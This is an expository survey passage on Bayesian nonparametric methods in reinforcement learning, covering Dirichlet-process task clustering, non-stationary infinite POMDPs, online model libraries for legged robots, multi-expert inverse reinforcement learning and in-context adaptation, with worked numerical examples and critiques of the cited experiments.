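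Suppose an agent has solved nine mazes in which the floor colors carry different penalties, six from class 1 and three from class 2. With α = 1, the next maze belongs to class 1 with probability 60%, to class 2 with probability 30% and to a new class with probability 10%. The agent steps on a red square and loses 5. That loss has probability 0.05 in class 1, 0.6 in class 2 and 0.1 in a new class, so the class probabilities become 13.6%, 81.8% and 4.5%. Because the maze is now probably in class 2, the agent has good estimates of the other colors' penalties after one step. If it then receives two penalties that are each ten times as probable in a new class as in class 1 or class 2, the probability of a new class rises to 32% and then 83%, and the agent relies mainly on its general prior.

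In *Transfer Learning in Sequential Decision Problems*, Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli (2012) tested hierarchical transfer in a colored maze and a real-time strategy game. Transfer significantly sped up learning when the tasks were hierarchically related.

*Bayesian Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning* (Lazaric and Ghavamzadeh, 2010) clusters tasks by their value functions, because quite different MDPs can have similar value functions. The value of a state is modeled as a weighted sum of fixed features. Tasks in the same class draw their weights from the same normal distribution, and a Dirichlet process prior means the number of classes need not be fixed in advance. The algorithm alternates between estimating each task's weights, using data from the other tasks in its class, and reassigning tasks to classes by Gibbs sampling. Because a value function describes one policy, the classes can change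 whenever the agent improves its policy, so the algorithm has to cluster the tasks again.

Their first test used artificial regression tasks from four classes, with 20 to 100 tasks and 20 to 100 samples per task. Forcing all the tasks into one class cut the prediction error by 30–54% compared with learning each task separately. Leaving the number of classes open cut it by 46–78%. Giving the program the correct classes in advance helped significantly only with 20 samples per task, and by at most about 5 percentage points. Having to infer the classes therefore added little error, at least when the data came from the assumed model.

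The second test, balancing a pendulum on a cart, did not guarantee this. Its tasks came from two groups with different masses and pole lengths. Learning each task separately took about 1,200 samples per task to converge. With ten tasks and at most 500 samples each, both shared methods did better than separate learning, and the method with an open number of classes gained an advantage over the single-class one as samples accumulated. With very few tasks, it had no clear advantage.

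Two other works extended this approach. *Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning in Partially Observable Stochastic Environments* (2009) clustered policies across environments whose states are partly hidden. Liu, Guo and Brunskill (2016) bounded the number of steps on which an agent acts suboptimally over a series of tasks, assuming the tasks come from a finite number of clusters.

Clustering suits tasks that come in distinct kinds, but many tasks vary continuously. Doshi-Velez and Konidaris (2013), in *Hidden Parameter Markov Decision Processes*, give the example of an agent that swings bats of different weights and lengths. A Dirichlet-process mixture would have to divide the range of weights into arbitrary classes. Their model instead describes each task by a few hidden numbers and uses a related prior, the Indian buffet process, so that how many of them matter need not be fixed in advance.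 They fitted it to seven combinations of pole mass and length in a pole-balancing task and tested it on 25 combinations. Its squared error in predicting changes in the pole's angular velocity was a sixth that of a single model that pooled all the earlier data, but the two models' overall prediction errors were almost the same. The best policy in this task does not depend on mass or length, so the test measured prediction rather than control. The method assumes the agent knows when it has a new bat, which many of the later methods don't.

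### An infinite POMDP with changing rules

The infinite POMDP assumes that the world's rules never change, which is why its old counts slowed its learning in the tiger-3 problem. *A Non-Stationary Infinite Partially-Observable Markov Decision Process* (Chatzis and Kosmopoulos, 2014) lets the transition probabilities vary over time. At each step, the model can add a new version of these probabilities, and it uses one of the versions so far. Recent versions are more likely to be chosen.

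If each new version takes 10% of the remaining weight on average, versions at least 50 steps old together get only 0.5% of the prior probability. This helps an agent discard outdated experience, but a situation that returns after a long absence also starts with little weight. A Chinese restaurant process would weight it by how long it had lasted.

Chatzis and Kosmopoulos kept the infinite POMDP's forward search and compared total rewards after 200 learning episodes. Medusa, an older learner in the comparison, was given the true number of states.

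| Problem | Medusa | Infinite POMDP | Non-stationary version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tiger-3 (changes over time) | −40.26 | −42.07 | −35.19 |
| Tiger | 0.83 | 4.06 | 4.64 |
| Shuttle | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Network | 6,671 | 6,508 | 6,749 |
| Gridworld | −49 | −13 | −12 |

The gain on tiger-3 is in the expected direction, but the evidence is weak. The results have no error margins, and the infinite POMDP's rewards on the other four problems are identical to those Doshi-Velez published in 2009, which suggests that Chatzis and Kosmopoulos did not rerun it. Their model also gained on the ordinary tiger problem, where a model of change should have no advantage because the rules never change. Differences between the two programs, or chance, may therefore account for part of the gain on tiger-3.

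### One step of an online learner

From 2018, researchers combined the Chinese restaurant process with neural networks. In *Deep Online Learning via Meta-Learning*, Nagabandi, Finn and Levine (2018) built a library of networks that each predict how a robot's body will respond to its actions. The robot receives no signal when its situation changes, for instance when a motor fails.

They first train one set of network weights on varied practice tasks, so that a few small adjustments on new data improve the predictions a great deal. Every network in the library starts from these weights. At each time step, the algorithm then goes through a loop:

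1. It scores the most recent transitions under every stored network. It also scores a candidate, which it makes by adjusting the starting weights on other nearby data, so that the candidate does not get credit for fitting its own test.
2. It multiplies each stored network's score by the expected number of past steps that belong to that network, and the candidate's score by α.
3. It adjusts every network by one gradient step, scaled by the network's probability.
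4. If the candidate is more probable than each stored network, it joins the library, and the algorithm recomputes the probabilities.
5. A controller uses the most likely network to plan a sequence of actions.

Suppose a legged robot has two networks, one for normal legs and one for a crippled front leg. The algorithm checks ten recent predictions and assumes that errors have a standard deviation of 0.1.

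| Network | Past steps, or α | Typical error | Score relative to a perfect fit | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal legs | 600 | 0.20 | 2 × 10⁻⁹ | 0.001% |
| Crippled front leg | 400 | 0.13 | 2 × 10⁻⁴ | 97.3% |
| New candidate | 1 | 0.11 | 2 × 10⁻³ | 2.7% |

The algorithm reuses the second network, although the candidate fits the recent data slightly better. If the second network's typical error had also been 0.20, the candidate's probability would have been 99.9%, and the algorithm would have added it to the library as a third entry.

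### Robots on slopes and with failing legs

Nagabandi and colleagues compared this method with four others on simulated robots. Two used the same specially trained starting weights. One of these always adapted afresh from those weights, and the other kept adjusting a single network. The remaining two used an ordinary network, which one kept fixed and the other adjusted during the run.

The first test sent a two-legged robot over hills and basins steeper than any in its training. Both ordinary networks did badly, and the three methods with special starting weights performed similarly to one another. The algorithm used only one network, because a network that adapts so quickly can handle both uphill and downhill slopes. The number of networks in the library thus depends on how adaptable they are as well as on how varied the situations are.

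The mixture helped more when motors failed. With one constant fault, continually adjusting a single network worked well. When normal and crippled periods alternated every 500 steps, that network overfitted to the latest period and performed worse on earlier conditions, while the mixture detected the changes and returned to its stored networks. In a trial with a six-legged robot that walked, turned and sometimes had a crippled leg, the two methods performed within 10% of each other over the first 500 steps of normal walking. Over the last 500 steps of normal walking, the single network's performance was 200% lower.

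These results show that storing separate models can prevent forgetting. They are weaker evidence for the value of the Chinese restaurant process itself, because none of the four competing methods was a mixture with a fixed number of networks. With two alternating conditions, a library capped at two or three models might have done equally well.

### Growing libraries and types of task

Lifelong-learning methods apply the same rule to whole environments. *Lifelong Incremental Reinforcement Learning with Online Bayesian Inference* (2020) assigns each new environment to an existing cluster or a new one, without an outside signal that the environment has changed. *A Dirichlet Process Mixture of Robust Task Models* (2022) expands a neural network when the Dirichlet process adds a cluster, so that learning a new task does not interfere with older ones. The method outperformed existing ones on robot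 navigation and locomotion.

The effect of α depends on whether the items are environments or time steps. With α = 1, the prior probability of a new cluster is 1/21 after 20 environments but 1/20,001 after 20,000 time steps. An online learner therefore needs stronger evidence to add a model late in a long run, even if new situations are just as common as before.

Meng and colleagues separated task recognition from the control of a particular body. They trained a task recognizer on a simplified agent with little more than a position and a velocity, using the last 48 steps of experience, and then reused it with four simulated robots. A Dirichlet-process mixture organizes the recognizer's internal representation. The method adds clusters for experience that fits existing ones poorly and merges redundant clusters when this improves the overall fit.

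Their method reduced the final tracking error by about 95% to 99.8% compared with four earlier methods. It used 38 million interactions across the four robots, whereas MELTS, one of the earlier methods, needed 160 million. But two of the earlier methods, including MELTS, already had richer priors over tasks than a single bell curve, so much of the gain probably comes from separating recognition from control. The training also used the true category of each task as a label, so the recognizer did not have to discover the task types from experience alone, which is the problem the Dirichlet process is meant to solve.

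### Regimes in a search space

Zhang and colleagues applied regime-adaptive search to molecules and fusion reactors. Each cluster in their method is a region of possible designs, and the regions do not change with time. Results vary smoothly in some regions and sharply in others, so a single model for the whole space would be a compromise. The mixture instead fits a separate model to each region, with its own smoothness and noise level.

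Clustering also affects which design to test next. The method chooses designs by expected improvement, the average amount by which a result would exceed the best so far, with worse results counting as zero. Suppose the best result is 5. For a new design, one regime predicts 2 and the other predicts 6, each with a standard deviation of 1, and the regimes are equally likely. The expected improvement is 0.54. If the method averaged the two predictions to 4 and ignored the disagreement, the expected improvement would be 0.08. Zhang and colleagues report that the method consistently outperformed strong competing methods on problems with several regimes. It favors a design whose regime is uncertain if one of the regimes predicts a high result, but it does not count the value of learning which regime applies.

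### Demonstrators with different goals

Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function from an expert's behavior. If the demonstrations come from several experts, a single reward function can misrepresent them all. For example, if one expert seeks red objects and avoids blue ones, and another does the opposite, averaging their preferences gives indifference to both colors.

Katupilla and Lakshminath (2026), in *Nonparametric Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Data-Parallel Gibbs Sampling*, build on a method by Choi and Kim that puts a Dirichlet-process prior on reward functions. Demonstrations in the same cluster share one list of reward weights. Gibbs sampling assigns demonstrations to clusters as it would noisy readings, but uses the probability of a demonstration's actions under a cluster's rewards instead of the density of a reading. In the model, experts usually, but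 not always, take the better actions.

The test world was a 10 × 10 grid of colored objects. Given 20 demonstrations from two types of expert, the sampler settled on two clusters after about 250 sweeps and sorted every demonstration correctly, for an adjusted Rand index of 1. A random grouping scores about 0 on this index. A standard method that fits one reward function scored 0 because it puts all the demonstrations in one cluster.

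The recovered rewards were much less accurate than the grouping of experts, partly because many reward functions can produce the same behavior. With each weight vector rescaled to length 1, the average distance from the true weights was 1.355, worse than the single-reward method's 1.194. Two orthogonal vectors of that length are about 1.41 apart.

Three types of expert were harder to separate. On the first grid, the sampler found three clusters, but its index was only 0.58. That grid had no blue objects, so the expert who liked blue could only avoid red. Just one of 20 other random grids had all three relevant colors. On that grid, the sampler found three clusters between sweeps 150 and 250 but then kept merging two of them, and its final index was 0.48. Changing α did not help, so Katupilla and Lakshminath conclude that the obstacle was overlap in the experts' behavior.

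They also divided the demonstrations among parallel workers, which each ran a sweep before the program combined their results.

| Workers | Speed-up over 100 sweeps | Adjusted Rand index |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 2.76 | 0.91 |
| 4 | 4.24 | 0.46 |
| 8 | 4.79 | 0.14 |
| 16 | 4.00 | 0.04 |

The program treated clusters from two workers as the same only if their reward weights agreed to within a millionth. Each worker adjusted its weights at random, so copies of one cluster drifted apart and became separate clusters. With 16 workers, the program produced 16 to 18 clusters from 20 demonstrations. Katupilla and Lakshminath propose having one process update all the weights, which would prevent the drift.

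### What controls the number of clusters

The concentration parameter α often matters less than its name suggests. With demonstrations from two experts, Katupilla and Lakshminath obtained the same three clusters with α = 1, 3 and 5 after 300 sweeps, and four clusters with α = 7 and 10. With α = 5, the prior mean is about 8.5 clusters for 20 demonstrations, but a run of 500 sweeps found the correct two, so the length of the run mattered at least as much as α.

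In the legged-robot example, raising α from 1 to 10 increases the candidate's probability only from 2.7% to 22%. Halving the assumed standard deviation of the errors, from 0.1 to 0.05, increases it to 97%, and the algorithm adds a network. A designer who sets the noise level by hand therefore also influences the number of clusters. The effect is stronger in larger problems. The two-legged robot's state has 21 numbers, so ten transitions give 210 prediction errors. Nagabandi and colleagues' model treats these errors as independent, but errors from the same moment often have a common cause, so the model overstates the evidence for or against each network.

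A Gibbs sampler can later empty an unnecessary cluster, and Meng and colleagues' program can merge one. Nagabandi and colleagues' loop only adds networks, so a network added by a false alarm is permanent. Unlike a sticky infinite hidden Markov model, the loop also does not account for which network was in use at the previous step. If situations last 500 steps on average, the current one should continue at each step with a probability of 99.8%, and using that probability would help prevent false alarms.

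Each entry also uses memory and computing time. For the two-legged robot, one network has about 525,000 weights, so a thousand of them would take about 2 gigabytes. Computing time is probably the tighter limit, because the loop scores and adjusts every stored network at every step. Deleting rarely used networks would help, but it has the same drawback as deleting rarely used states in an online infinite hidden Markov model.

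### Acting without testing the task

Most of these agents infer the current task from whatever experience they get, rather than choosing actions to identify it. Suppose a vehicle has two models of its brakes, normal with probability 80% and weak with probability 20%. Driving fast gives a reward of 10 with normal brakes and −100 with weak ones. Driving slowly gives 2, and testing the brakes gives −1 but reveals their condition.

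- An agent that acts on the most likely model drives fast and earns −12 on average.
- An agent that averages over both models drives slowly and earns 2.
- An agent that plans to learn tests the brakes first and earns 7.4 on average.

Nagabandi and colleagues' controller follows the first rule. This did little harm in their tests, because a robot with a crippled leg moves differently whatever it tries to do, so the controller can detect the change without a special experiment. A driver, by contrast, can learn whether the brakes work only by using them. The tree search on bandits with hidden clusters did plan for this kind of information, but in much smaller problems.

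### Adapting from context alone

An agent can also adapt without explicit clusters. In-context reinforcement learning uses a pretrained network that keeps its weights fixed and infers the task from the recent actions, observations and rewards in its input. *In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity* (Run and Ding, 2026) surveys this approach in changing environments. A longer history is usually better evidence while the task is stable. After a change, part of that history becomes misleading, but it may become useful again if the old situation returns.

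This approach needs no α and cannot create spurious clusters, but its memory is limited. If the input holds the last 1,000 steps and a situation returns after a longer absence, the agent no longer has its earlier data on that situation, while a library would still hold a model of it. Some systems retrieve old records from outside the input. Run and Ding point out that a retrieved record can resemble the present, or show high rewards, but no longer be valid. The scoring step in Nagabandi and colleagues' loop checks validity directly by comparing each stored model with the latest data.

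An in-context agent may have an advantage in exploration. If its training rewards the total return over a whole sequence of tasks, it can learn to test the brakes first because the result will help it later, but only for the kinds of uncertainty that its training includes. In Nagabandi and colleagues' experiments, the method that started adapting from the same weights each time fell behind when tasks were far from its training. An agent whose weights never change may have the same difficulty.

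There is little evidence on which approach adapts better to change. Run and Ding note that many evaluations of in-context agents test new tasks or longer records, which doesn't show whether an agent recovers after a change or ignores outdated evidence. They recommend measuring recovery after each change, how much outdated records affect the agent, and whether it reuses old experience when a situation returns. The alternating faults in Nagabandi and colleagues' experiments would be a suitable test for both kinds of agent.
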